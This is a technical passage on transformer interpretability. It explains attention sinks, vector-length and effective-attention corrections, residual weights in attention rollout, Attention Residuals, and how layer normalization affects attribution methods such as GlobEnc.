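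[SEP] is an early example of an attention sink. In decoder models the sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. The share was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. A rollout built from raw weights will therefore assign a great deal to a token that often has no meaning of its own. (The causal mask also favours the first token, for a separate reason that has nothing to do with vector length.)

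The usual explanation is that a head with nothing useful to collect must still put its weight somewhere, because each row has to sum to 1. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), on diffusion language models, uses the triangle inequality to show why a short vector is a good place for it:

‖Σ_j A_ij f(x_j)‖ ≤ Σ_j A_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

If most of a head's attention weight falls on a very short value vector, the head adds little, and the residual connection passes the old vector on almost unchanged. Barbero and colleagues show this in the first layer of Gemma 7B, where one head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest.

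Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks because sinks slow the mixing of information between positions. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other positions' vectors if they had removed the beginning marker. This test is confounded, because a model trained with the marker may work badly without it. In small models they trained with a fixed marker, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their comparison of models trained on different context lengths is better evidence. Sinks barely formed in models trained on contexts of 128 tokens and became more common as the context grew, as one would expect if longer inputs need more protection against mixing.

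Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured the lengths of value vectors before the output projection in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The first token's vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as an ordinary token's. The other tokens' vectors varied little in length within each head, so in models like these the length correction mainly corrects the first token's attention weight.

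Correcting for length reduces the first token's share, but that share can still be the largest. Suppose the first token gets 80% of the weight and its value vector has length 0.1, while all the others have length 1. Its weighted length is 0.08, and those of the other tokens add up to 0.2. Its share falls from 80% to 29%, but with a hundred other tokens that is probably still far more than any one of them has. Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which position had the largest product of weight and length. In 60% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B and 51% in Gemma 7B, it was the first token more often than it was the current token, and more often than it was any of the remaining positions combined. In the other three models, the largest group of heads had no position that led in this way.

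Researchers disagree about whether the sink tokens' remaining contribution matters. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports an experiment that set the first token's value vector to zero in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention on average. It concludes that the vector carries no useful meaning in these heads. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that also process audio and video, argues that short sink vectors are not redundant, partly because adding information to the sink tokens improved performance. That result shows that the model can use information added to these tokens, but not that the original short vectors already held any. Some sinks also have long value vectors, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points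 out that such a sink can dominate the output at many positions at once.

### Image transformers and register tokens

Sinks with long vectors are easiest to find in image models, where they are often patches of plain background. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites early evidence that such patches have value outputs near zero, as [SEP] does in BERT. Darcet and colleagues proposed a different account in 2024. As *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) summarizes it, large image transformers reuse patches in redundant areas of the image as working space. The vectors that enter a layer at these positions become exceptionally long, lose most of the detail of their own patch and hold information about the whole image. A token with such a long vector can still have a short value vector. Darcet and colleagues suggested adding a few extra tokens to the input, called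 registers, for the model to use instead. That requires retraining, but *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to particular neurons and imitates registers in an already trained model by editing those neurons' activations.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that both accounts are right about different heads of the same model. In DINOv2-G, a large image transformer, they plotted every sink by the length of its value vector and by how similar its effect was across positions. One cluster, the no-op sinks, was mostly in the early and middle layers and had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. The other, in deeper layers, had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector at every position, which they call broadcasting. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero made little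 difference to the model's final patch vectors, while removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did change them.

The length correction should therefore reduce the scores of no-op sinks and leave those of broadcasting sinks roughly unchanged. This is correct for a single layer, because a broadcasting sink does contribute. But if a background patch has collected its content from other patches in the image, those patches should get the score. Multiplying across layers moves some of the score back to them, though the identity matrix keeps at least half of it on the background patch in every layer.

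Registers do not solve this for rollout. Fesser and colleagues found that in a version of DINOv2-G with registers, the registers took over most of the sink attention and included both kinds of sink. A register starts from the same learned vector for every image, so its rollout score cannot be matched to any part of the image.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues had taken a different approach to weights that have no effect, based on their proof that different attention weights can give the same output when the input is longer than the head dimension. For example, suppose the transformed value vectors of three tokens are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2, and so do the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The difference between them, (0.2, −0.4, 0.2), is in the null space, meaning that it gives zero when multiplied by the value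 vectors.

Effective attention is the attention weights minus their projection onto the null space. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which again gives an output of 2. Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention for BERT on Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens. It correlated less with raw attention as the texts got longer, and it lacked raw attention's peaks on [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. This agrees with the results from vector lengths for the same tokens.

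When the input has no more tokens than the head dimension (64 in BERT) and no value vector is a linear combination of the others, the null space contains only the zero vector, so effective attention is identical to raw attention, however short some of the value vectors are. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure, by contrast, adjusts the weights at any input length, but it does not remove the ambiguity that Brunner and colleagues found. In the three-token example, it gives scores of (0.4, 0.4, 1.2) for the first set of weights and (0.2, 1.2, 0.6) for the second, although both sets produce the same output.

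The ambiguity is less serious if the model could not have produced the other weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues considered how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them, a step in which the size of the key vectors also matters. A more practical obstacle for rollout is that effective attention can contain negative numbers and its rows need not sum to 1 (those in the example sum to 0.86), so its entries cannot be read as shares and multiplied through the layers. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) raises the same objection and proposes a different projection, "efficient" attention, that yields a probability distribution. Brunner and colleagues had considered requiring a probability distribution too, but the result would no longer separate cleanly into a part that affects the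 output and a part that does not, and they were unsure how to interpret it.

### When contributions cancel

Vector length does not measure direction. Suppose a head adds three weighted vectors, (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). Their lengths are 3, 2 and 1, so by length the first token supplies half of the total and the third only a sixth. But the first two vectors largely cancel, so the output is (1, 1), and the third token supplies all of its second entry.

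Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take direction into account by projecting each weighted vector onto the output. With o_i for the attention output at position i, the score is

c_ij = ⟨o_i, A_ij f(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = A_ij · (‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖) · cos(o_i, f(x_j))

The scores in a row sum to 1. In the example they are 1.5, −1 and 0.5. A negative score means that the token's contribution points against the direction of the output. For a layer with several heads, o_i is the sum over all heads, so a head that adds little to the layer's output gets small scores.

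To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in each head and layer, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. They tested four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and educational web pages. Raw attention gave the worst ranking, and weighting by length improved it. The projection, ranked by absolute value, did best for every model and at every rate of removal. They left sink tokens out of the removals because deleting them does disproportionate damage to the results of the other measures, so raw attention ranked last even with its best-known failure excluded. These experiments score tokens within single heads, so they do not show that a rollout built from such scores would be better.

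The direction of value vectors also complicates the view that sinks are no-ops. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the first token's value vector pointed slightly away from those of the other tokens, with typical cosines of −0.1 to −0.2. They read this as a small subtraction from what the other tokens add, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone similarly describe sinks as actively suppressing information. A short vector can have this effect because the other vectors point in different directions, so their sum is shorter than their lengths added together. In the earlier example, the first token has a weighted length of 0.08. If the remaining weight is spread evenly over a hundred tokens, their weighted lengths add up to 0.2. But if the cosine between any two of their vectors is 0.1, as is typical for the Llama and Mistral models, the sum of these vectors has a length of only 0.066. The first token's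 vector is then longer than that sum, though still tiny compared with the vector on the residual connection.

Value zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero, instead of measuring their length, and measures how far another position's vector turns at the end of the layer. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in speech recognition models for French, where "livre" and "livres" sound the same and the model must use the article to choose the spelling. Both measures behaved plausibly, value zeroing most clearly. Another way to handle cancellation is to measure the distance between each contribution and the output. This is usually combined with layer normalization and makes most sense together with it.

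### Putting lengths into the rollout product

To use lengths in rollout, one needs one matrix per layer with rows that sum to 1. Kobayashi and colleagues give the version for several heads, in which one first adds up everything that position i receives from position j and then takes the length:

N_ij = ‖Σ_h A^h_ij f_h(x_j)‖

Mohebbi and colleagues instead take the length for each head and average the results. The order matters if two heads bring opposite vectors from the same token. These cancel in the first version and count in full in the second. Dividing by the row total then gives a contribution matrix,

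C_ij = N_ij / Σ_k N_ik

which takes the place of the averaged attention matrix, so that each layer becomes 0.5C + 0.5I. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's scores, summed over heads, would meet the requirement on row sums without any division, but like effective attention they can be negative.

In the two-token case from the beginning, the attention weights were (0.8, 0.2), and the corresponding row of C is (0.33, 0.67). If the first token's position is the one receiving, mixing with the identity matrix gives (0.67, 0.33) instead of (0.9, 0.1), so the second token's score more than triples in a single layer. Most published tests of rollout with such matrices also correct for layer normalization.

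Dividing by the row total discards the overall size of what attention adds. Suppose a layer has a single head, which at some position puts 95% of its weight on a sink whose vector has practically no length and 5% on an ordinary word whose vector has length 1. The weighted lengths are 0 and 0.05, and division turns them into 0 and 1. The word then receives the entire half of the row that rollout reserves for attention, although the head only added a vector of length 0.05 to a residual vector that may be hundreds of times longer. Raw attention would have given the word 0.025 and the sink 0.475, which is also wrong. Almost everything at this position came through the residual connection, and no correction to the attention matrix can account for this while the residual weight stays fixed at 0.5.

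## How much weight the residual connection should get

Abnar and Zuidema derived the 0.5 weight in rollout from the algebra of a simplified layer, not from measurements. Weighting the old vector and the attention output equally makes sense only if they are about the same length. Rollout also uses the same weight for every layer, position and input.

For each position i, rollout assigns other positions a 0.5(1 − A_ii) share of the new vector, where A_ii is the position's average attention to itself. This share cannot exceed 50%, and it stays close to 50% unless the position attends heavily to itself.

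### The context-mixing ratio

A year after their work on vector lengths, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured this share. They split the sum that the residual connection produces into the part that comes from position i and the part that comes from everywhere else:

own_i = x_i + Σ_h A^h_ii f_h(x_i)

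context_i = Σ_(j≠i) Σ_h A^h_ij f_h(x_j)

The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

r_i = ‖context_i‖ / (‖context_i‖ + ‖own_i‖)

Suppose a layer has one head, and position i gives a weight of 0.1 to itself and weights of 0.6 and 0.3 to two other positions. Let x_i be (2.8, 4) and let the three transformed value vectors be (2, 0), (1, 1) and (2, −2). The own part is (2.8, 4) + 0.1 × (2, 0) = (3, 4), with length 5. The context part is 0.6 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (2, −2) = (1.2, 0), with length 1.2. The ratio is 1.2/6.2, or 19%, whereas rollout would give 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The two weighted context vectors each have a length of about 0.85, but their second entries cancel when added, and the ratio uses only the length of the sum. The full measure also passes both parts through the layer normalization that follows.

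### Measurements in BERT and RoBERTa

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio at every position and layer for 992 Wikipedia sequences with an average length of 122 tokens. They also calculated the ratios that simpler methods imply. The table gives the mean in percent, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses:

| Basis of the ratio | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, no residual connection | 97.1 (45.0–100.0) | 95.8 (3.8–100.0) |
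| Vector lengths, no residual connection | 85.2 (4.9–100.0) | 84.4 (13.8–100.0) |
| Rollout's rule, 0.5A + 0.5I | 48.6 (22.5–50.0) | 47.9 (1.9–50.0) |
| Vector lengths with the residual connection | 22.3 (2.0–65.7) | 19.6 (1.8–69.9) |
| The same with layer normalization | 18.8 (1.3–61.3) | 16.2 (1.5–73.4) |

Rollout's rule thus overstates the average mixing in these models by a factor of two and a half to three. Most of the correction comes from including the residual vector at its true length, and layer normalization lowers the mixing ratio by about three more percentage points. The rule also understates mixing at some positions, which take well over half of their new vector from other tokens.

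The averages are quite stable. Across 25 BERT-base models trained from different random seeds, the mean ratio was 17.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. On three datasets of much shorter texts, it stayed between 18.3% and 18.6%. The ratio varies more with model size, falling from 37.3% in BERT-tiny (two layers) to 26% to 27% in two models with four layers, 18.7% with eight layers and 14.9% in BERT-large (24 layers). RoBERTa is an exception, with a higher ratio in its large version (19.7%) than in its base version (16.2%).

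Within a model, the ratio varies by layer and token. It tends to fall with depth, with a rank correlation of −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base. In BERT-base's middle and later layers, masked positions have ratios of 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% overall, which makes sense because a masked position has no word of its own to preserve. Common words also take in more context than rare ones in BERT-base and BERT-large, but in the smaller BERT models this tendency is absent or reversed. So even a well-chosen constant would be wrong for some tokens, including masked positions, which people often want explained.

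Kobayashi and colleagues offer two explanations for why attention adds so little. For the first, they estimated how much the map from x to the transformed value vectors, summed over heads, stretches or shrinks a random vector. The average factor was 0.88 in BERT-base, 0.80 in BERT-large and 1.86 in BERT-tiny, which fits the differences in mixing. But a 12% reduction is too small to lower the mixing ratio from one half to one fifth, and RoBERTa-base has a very low ratio despite a factor of 1.30. Their second explanation, that heads put much of their weight on tokens with short vectors, probably matters more. Adding vectors that point in different directions shortens the result further.

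Context can be important to the model's answer even when the ratio is low. For example, the choice between a singular and a plural verb may depend on only a small change in one direction, which a short vector can supply.

### Recovering the input token

Kobayashi and colleagues note that their result agrees with an experiment by Brunner and colleagues, who used a linear map to recover 93% of input tokens from BERT's last layer. If each layer mixes in only a little from other tokens, a vector can keep a recognizable trace of its own token through every layer. Brunner and colleagues found further support for this by training the map on one layer and applying it to others. A map trained on the last layer worked about as well or better on almost all the earlier ones, but one trained on the first layer recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens in layers 11 and 12. The trace that remains in the last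 layer is apparently present from early on, while some of the features that identify a token in layer 1 disappear or change in later layers. Matching vectors by angle also worked better than matching by distance, so a vector's direction seems to carry most of the token's identity.

The gradient measurements from the same paper look harder to reconcile with a low mixing ratio. They give a position's own token a median share of only 30.6% after the first layer, whereas the mixing ratio suggests a share nearer 80%. Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient ignores the input vector's length. The gradients also cover the feed-forward network and any change in the attention weights.

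The two measures also differ in a simpler way, which is how they count context. Suppose a position's own part has length 4 and each of 57 other tokens contributes a vector of length 0.16, all at right angles to one another. The gradient shares add up the 58 lengths separately, so the own part's share is 4/13.1, or 31%. Adding the 57 context vectors together first gives a sum of length only 1.2, so the own part's share is 4/5.2, or 77%.

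This matters for rollout, which needs a separate score for every source position. A contribution matrix that normalizes all the individual lengths, including the residual vector's, would put 0.31 on the diagonal in this example, which is less than rollout's 0.5. To preserve the mixing ratio instead, one fixes the total share of the other positions at r_i and divides only that total among them. With ordinary attention weights, the corresponding residual weight is

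ρ_i = 1 − r_i / (1 − A_ii)

With the BERT-base averages, r = 0.188 and 1 − A_ii = 0.971, this comes to 0.81. The claim that 0.5 is too low thus depends on treating the context as one combined vector. Other treatments are possible, but this one is reasonable because the layer adds the combined vector.

### What a larger residual weight does to rollout

Small errors in each layer compound because rollout multiplies the layers' matrices together. Under the original rule, the path that follows the residual connection through 12 layers keeps 0.5^12 of the weight, or about 0.0002. If each layer preserves 81%, the path that stays at its own position keeps 0.81^12, or about 0.08, which is more than 300 times as much. Deeper models mix less per layer but still mix more in total. With the measured averages, the path that stays at its own position keeps 39% of the weight in BERT-tiny, which has two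 layers, 8% in BERT-base and 2% in BERT-large.

The residual weight also affects how much short and long chains of attention contribute to the result. With a weight of 0.5 and 12 layers, the average path takes six attention steps, and paths with at most two steps make up 2% of the total weight. With a weight of 0.8, the average drops to 2.4 steps, and paths with at most two make up 56%. Rollout with the original rule therefore mostly shows long chains of attention, which account for much less of the vector if the measured ratios are right.

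If attention is completely even across 58 tokens in all 12 layers, the original rule gives a position's own token a score of 1.75% and every other token 1.72%. A residual weight of 0.81 raises the position's own token to 9.6% and lowers each of the others to 1.6%. The 9.6% is close to the 10.7% that Brunner and colleagues found with gradients after the last layer, but the agreement may be luck, since the two approaches differ widely after layer 1.

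The ranking of the other tokens can change as well. In the three-token example, a general residual weight ρ turns the four terms of the rollout into

R_2 = ρ² I + ρ(1 − ρ)(A_1 + A_2) + (1 − ρ)² A_2 A_1

With ρ = 0.8, the first term has a weight of 0.64, the two single attention steps have 0.16 each, and the chain of two has only 0.04. The scores for CLS become:

| Residual weight | CLS | key | cabinets |
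|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.370 | 0.320 | 0.310 |
| 0.8 | 0.707 | 0.123 | 0.170 |

"Key" and "cabinets" have swapped places because a larger residual weight increases the contribution of the direct step in layer 2 relative to the two-step chain. The order reverses at a residual weight of 0.524, just above one half. This example doesn't show whether measured weights improve rollout on real models, and most tests of that also change how layer normalization is treated.

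### Growing vectors in pre-normalization decoders

BERT and RoBERTa are post-LN models, so the vectors that enter each layer have roughly comparable lengths. Most current language models are pre-LN decoders, which do not normalize the running sum, often called the residual stream, between layers. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) explains that in models such as Pythia and Qwen, each block adds its update to this sum, so the sum's length grows with depth.

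*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of the growth. If L earlier updates are independent random vectors of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is L, so the stream has a length of about √L. The next update must be about that long to influence the stream effectively, for example to overwrite it. Normalization gives every layer an input of similar size, so the layer has to learn to produce longer outputs. The paper suggests that it does so mainly through the learned scale in its normalization step. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes faster growth, proportional to L, and found that deeper layers in its pre-LN baseline did learn increasingly large outputs. The two estimates are compatible because the √L estimate assumes updates of constant length and unrelated directions.

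Neither kind of growth fits a residual weight of 0.5 throughout the network. If every update were as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, the stream would become √2 times longer at each step. Over the 27 transformer blocks of the Kimi Team's larger models, its length would grow by a factor of more than 11,000, whereas growth in proportion to depth would give a factor of about 27.

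If the stream's length instead grows in proportion to depth, a rough calculation suggests that the residual weight should rise from one half or less near the bottom to perhaps 0.8 or more near the top. The last of the 27 blocks would then lengthen the stream from 26 units to 27. If its update points the same way as the stream, the update has length 1, and the old vector's share of their combined length is 26/27, or 96%. If the update is at right angles to the stream, its length is √(27² − 26²), or 7.3, and the old vector's share is 78%. (An update that partly opposes the stream could be longer still.) At the second block, where the stream goes from 1 unit to 2, the corresponding shares are 50% and 37%.

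Real models need not follow such a smooth curve. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that the stream's length grows sharply at the deepest layers it examined, which would mean large updates and a smaller residual weight there. The growth can also be large. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) found that, in one configuration, an ordinary baseline's stream was about 120 times longer than that of a design meant to make the layers independent of the stream's length. The paper also cites evidence that later blocks in pre-LN models pass on their input almost unchanged.

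These figures are not context-mixing ratios, because the stream's length reflects feed-forward updates as well as attention, and an attention output includes what a position takes from itself. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) comes closer to what rollout needs. It measures the attention and feed-forward outputs of Llama 3.1 70B separately, by their length relative to the stream and their angle to it. To get a residual weight for each layer of a decoder, one could start from such measurements and then separate each position's own contribution from the rest.

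### Attention Residuals

The Kimi Team changed the residual connection itself. In an ordinary pre-LN model, the input to each layer is the sum of the token embedding and all earlier layer outputs, every one with a coefficient of 1. *Attention Residuals* replaces these coefficients with learned weights. The team counts each attention step and each feed-forward network as a layer of its own. With v_0 for the embedding and v_i for the output of layer i, the input to layer l at a given position is

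h_l = Σ_i α_(i→l) v_i, with i from 0 to l − 1

α_(i→l) = exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_m exp(w_l · RMSNorm(v_m))

where w_l is a learned vector and RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. The weights sum to 1 and differ between positions and inputs. This is attention across layers instead of across tokens.

Rollout's identity matrix has no counterpart in this design, because no layer simply passes its input on to the next. One has to keep a separate record of the tokens behind each v_i and mix the records with the model's own weights. Take a network with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks, and let the weights be the same at every position. If the second layer mixes its sources with weights α_0 and α_1, and the final output uses β_0, β_1 and β_2, the token shares are

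R = β_0 I + β_1 A_1 + β_2 α_0 A_2 + β_2 α_1 A_2 A_1

These are the same four terms as in ordinary rollout, which gives each a weight of ¼. Here the model computes the weights, and it can, for instance, use the first layer's output in the final result but not in the second layer's input.

The learned residual weights α don't directly measure how much each source contributes. RMSNorm applies only when the model computes α, and the vectors it then adds keep their original lengths, so a large weight can go with a small contribution, as in ordinary attention. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) tested the learned weights by masking groups of sources and rescaling the rest, and found that a group's average weight and its causal importance can differ sharply.

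The learned weights are still relevant to the fixed rule. In a model with 16 attention layers and 16 feed-forward layers, the Kimi Team found that each layer gave most weight to the output just before it, but that the token embedding kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention. The validation loss was 1.766 with ordinary residual connections, 1.749 with learned weights that stayed the same for every input, and 1.737 with the full method, in which the weights depend on the input. About two fifths of the improvement came from varying the weights with the input, which no constant residual weight can reproduce.

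Large models use Block Attention Residuals, a version that needs fewer resources. It adds up the layer outputs within each block with coefficients of 1, so their relative lengths still matter there, as in an ordinary decoder. It applies learned weights only to the embedding, the finished block sums and the current partial sum. In the Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model, this method stopped output lengths from growing steadily with depth. They rose within each block and dropped back at the next boundary.

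*DepthBench* (2026) unexpectedly found that, in this version, the learned weights on the running sum are close to zero until the first block is complete. Each layer in that block therefore reads the token embeddings again and hardly uses the results of the layers before it. For these layers, the raw attention weights do apply to nearly unmixed tokens, and multiplying their matrices would produce chains of attention that barely exist in the model. The design has already spread beyond the original experiments. *DepthBench* takes its settings partly from Kimi K3, a later model by the same team, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of four transformer layers. If rollout code adds an identity matrix to every layer, it represents a connection that these models do not have.

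## Layer normalization and measuring contribution by distance

The residual connection is easy to attribute because it only adds vectors, so each source's vector remains a separate term in the sum. In BERT, layer normalization then divides that sum by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on all the sources. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that holding the standard deviation at its observed value still gives every source its own exact term. Two extensions of rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI, build on this result and differ mainly in how they turn each source's vector into a score.

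### Splitting a normalized sum

Let y be the vector that enters the normalization at some position, and let y_j be the part of it that comes from source j, so that y = Σ_j y_j. For the position itself, y_j includes the residual vector. Write m(y) for the mean of the entries of y, s(y) for their standard deviation, γ and β for the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry. Then

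LN(y) = γ ⊙ (y − m(y)) / s(y) + β

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so one can subtract the mean from each part separately. Multiplication by γ also splits. Only s(y) does not, because the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. If one uses the same observed s(y) for every part, the result is

LN(y) = Σ_j g(y_j) + β, with g(y_j) = γ ⊙ (y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)

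This involves no approximation. The shift β is the same for every input and doesn't come from any token, so Kobayashi and colleagues leave it out.

Since s(y) divides every term at a position by the same number, it doesn't change each source's share. Any change in the shares comes from subtracting the means and from γ, which enlarges some entries and shrinks others. Normalization lowers the average context-mixing ratio from 19.1% to 14.9% in BERT-large, but only from 19.8% to 19.7% in RoBERTa-large. In BERT-base, it weakens the rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and its mixing ratio from −0.84 to −0.54. A uniform reduction would have left that correlation unchanged, so γ must affect some tokens more than others.

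Pre-LN models don't need the split at this step because they normalize each x_j separately before computing its value vector. The normalization becomes part of f, and the residual sum stays as it is. The split matters when dividing a residual stream vector among the earlier layers that added to it, for example at the final normalization before the output.

### Why the split is not a prediction

The terms describe one forward pass. They do not show what the output would have been without one of the sources, because removing a source also changes s(y).

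Suppose a position's own part is (1, −1, 1, −1), the context part is (3, −3, 3, −3), and γ is 1 in every entry. The two parts sum to (4, −4, 4, −4), which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, so the normalized vector is (1, −1, 1, −1). The split attributes a quarter of this vector to the position itself and three quarters to the context. Removing the context leaves the normalized vector unchanged, because the own part has a standard deviation of 1 and also normalizes to (1, −1, 1, −1). If the split were read as a prediction, the result would be (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25) instead.

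The example is extreme because the two parts point in exactly the same direction. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in a real model, GPT-2 Small. They estimated how much each attention head contributes to the logit of the correct next token, the score from which the model computes that token's probability. One estimate held the standard deviation of the final normalization fixed, which is common practice in research on the internals of language models. They compared it with the direct effect, for which they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and normalized again:

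direct effect = LN(r) W_U − LN(r − c) W_U

where r is the final vector on the residual stream, c is the head's output and W_U maps vectors to logits. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the effect.

Baroni and colleagues also built a version of GPT-2 Small without this problem. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalization with a constant, one normalization at a time, and continued training so that the model could adapt. The final loss on web text was 3.08, against 3.01 for a control model that had the same extra training but kept its normalizations. The error was zero in the altered model, as it must be when nothing nonlinear remains between a head's output and the logits. It was 58% in the control, so the extra training did not cause the improvement.

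These figures concern heads and the final output, so the 49% may not hold for tokens in a BERT layer. They do show that a share can differ greatly from an effect in practice. Removing an input token would also change the attention weights, which the split treats as constants. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that several newer attribution methods also hold the standard deviation constant, a simplification that gradients do not need.

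### GlobEnc

A post-LN layer normalizes twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward network. Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed the layer only through the first normalization. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis through the second, at the end of the layer, and then combined the layers by rollout.

For each receiving position i and source j, GlobEnc starts with everything that attention brings from j to i, and adds the residual vector if i and j are the same:

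u_ij = Σ_h A^h_ij f_h(x_j), plus x_i if j = i

The normalization after attention turns this into

p_ij = γ_1 ⊙ (u_ij − m(u_ij)) / s(u_i)

where u_i is the sum of all the u_ij. The feed-forward network contains a nonlinear function and cannot be split in the same way, so GlobEnc skips its output and follows only the residual connection around it. The final normalization then gives

q_ij = γ_2 ⊙ (p_ij − m(p_ij)) / s(v_i)

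where v_i is the complete vector that enters this normalization, including the output of the feed-forward network. The score for the pair is the length ‖q_ij‖. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives the attribution, and no identity matrix is necessary because q_ii already contains the residual vector.

Modarressi and colleagues point out that the feed-forward network still has some influence through s(v_i). But s(v_i) divides every score in row i equally, so scaling the row to sum to 1 cancels it.

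They tested each ingredient on BERT-base after fine-tuning it for three tasks: SST-2, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and HateXplain (hate speech). For each example they took the CLS row of the final product and computed its Spearman correlation with saliency. The averages over the validation sets were:

| What each layer's matrix contains | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
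| Attention weights, no residual connection | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual weight 0.5 (original rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual weights | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, residual weight 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with the residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
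| The same, plus the normalization after attention | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The original rollout is almost uncorrelated with saliency on MNLI and negatively correlated with it on SST-2 (−0.24). Misplaced special tokens cannot explain the SST-2 value by themselves. SST-2 sentences average about 25 tokens, and if rollout put the two least salient tokens at the top and ranked all the others in order of saliency, the correlation would still be 0.56.

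Most of the improvement comes from using vector lengths and adding the residual vector at its true size. Once lengths are included, replacing the fixed weight of 0.5 with the actual residual vector raises the correlation on SST-2 from 0.48 to 0.73, whereas the two normalizations together add only another 0.04. The row with measured residual weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because Modarressi and colleagues took those weights from GlobEnc's vectors, separately for each position and layer. The row therefore combines attention weights with information from the method under test.

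Multiplying the layers also raises the correlation with saliency. On SST-2, the correlation is −0.47 for GlobEnc's first-layer matrix alone, 0.41 for the last layer alone, and 0.77 for the product of all 12 layers. This supports the idea behind rollout more than Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, where the raw attention of the first layer did about as well as the whole product. Without the residual vector, however, multiplication raises the correlation of vector lengths only from 0.40 to 0.44.

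The pattern held in two other models. GlobEnc reached 0.83, 0.77 and 0.76 in BERT-large and 0.64, 0.68 and 0.47 in ELECTRA, an encoder with a different training objective. In both models, the original rollout had negative scores on SST-2 and MNLI.

### The collapse with one normalization

The strangest result in the table comes from adding only the normalization after attention. This normalization is part of the model, and the method already works well without it, but adding it lowers the correlation on SST-2 from 0.73 to −0.21. The correlation also collapses in BERT-large and ELECTRA.

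Modarressi and colleagues first checked whether the multiplication across layers was to blame. For 256 SST-2 sentences, they computed gradients between the vectors of neighbouring layers, multiplied them by the input vectors, and compared the result with each method's matrix for a single layer. The version with one normalization again agreed much less than the versions with none or both, so the problem arises within the layer. (The gradients took about two hours to compute. All the other matrices together took five seconds.)

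They then found that the learned scales γ_1 and γ_2 both contain outliers, entries at least three standard deviations from the mean. Across the layers, these outliers have a strong negative correlation, so where one scale is unusually high, the other tends to be unusually low. For example, let γ_1 be (1, 1, 10) and γ_2 be (1, 1, 0.1), and ignore the means and standard deviations. Two sources contribute (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the first is three times as long. After γ_1 the vectors are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and the second is more than three times as long. After γ_2 they are back to their original lengths. Measuring between the two normalizations would therefore rank the second source higher, although the first is longer in the layer's output.

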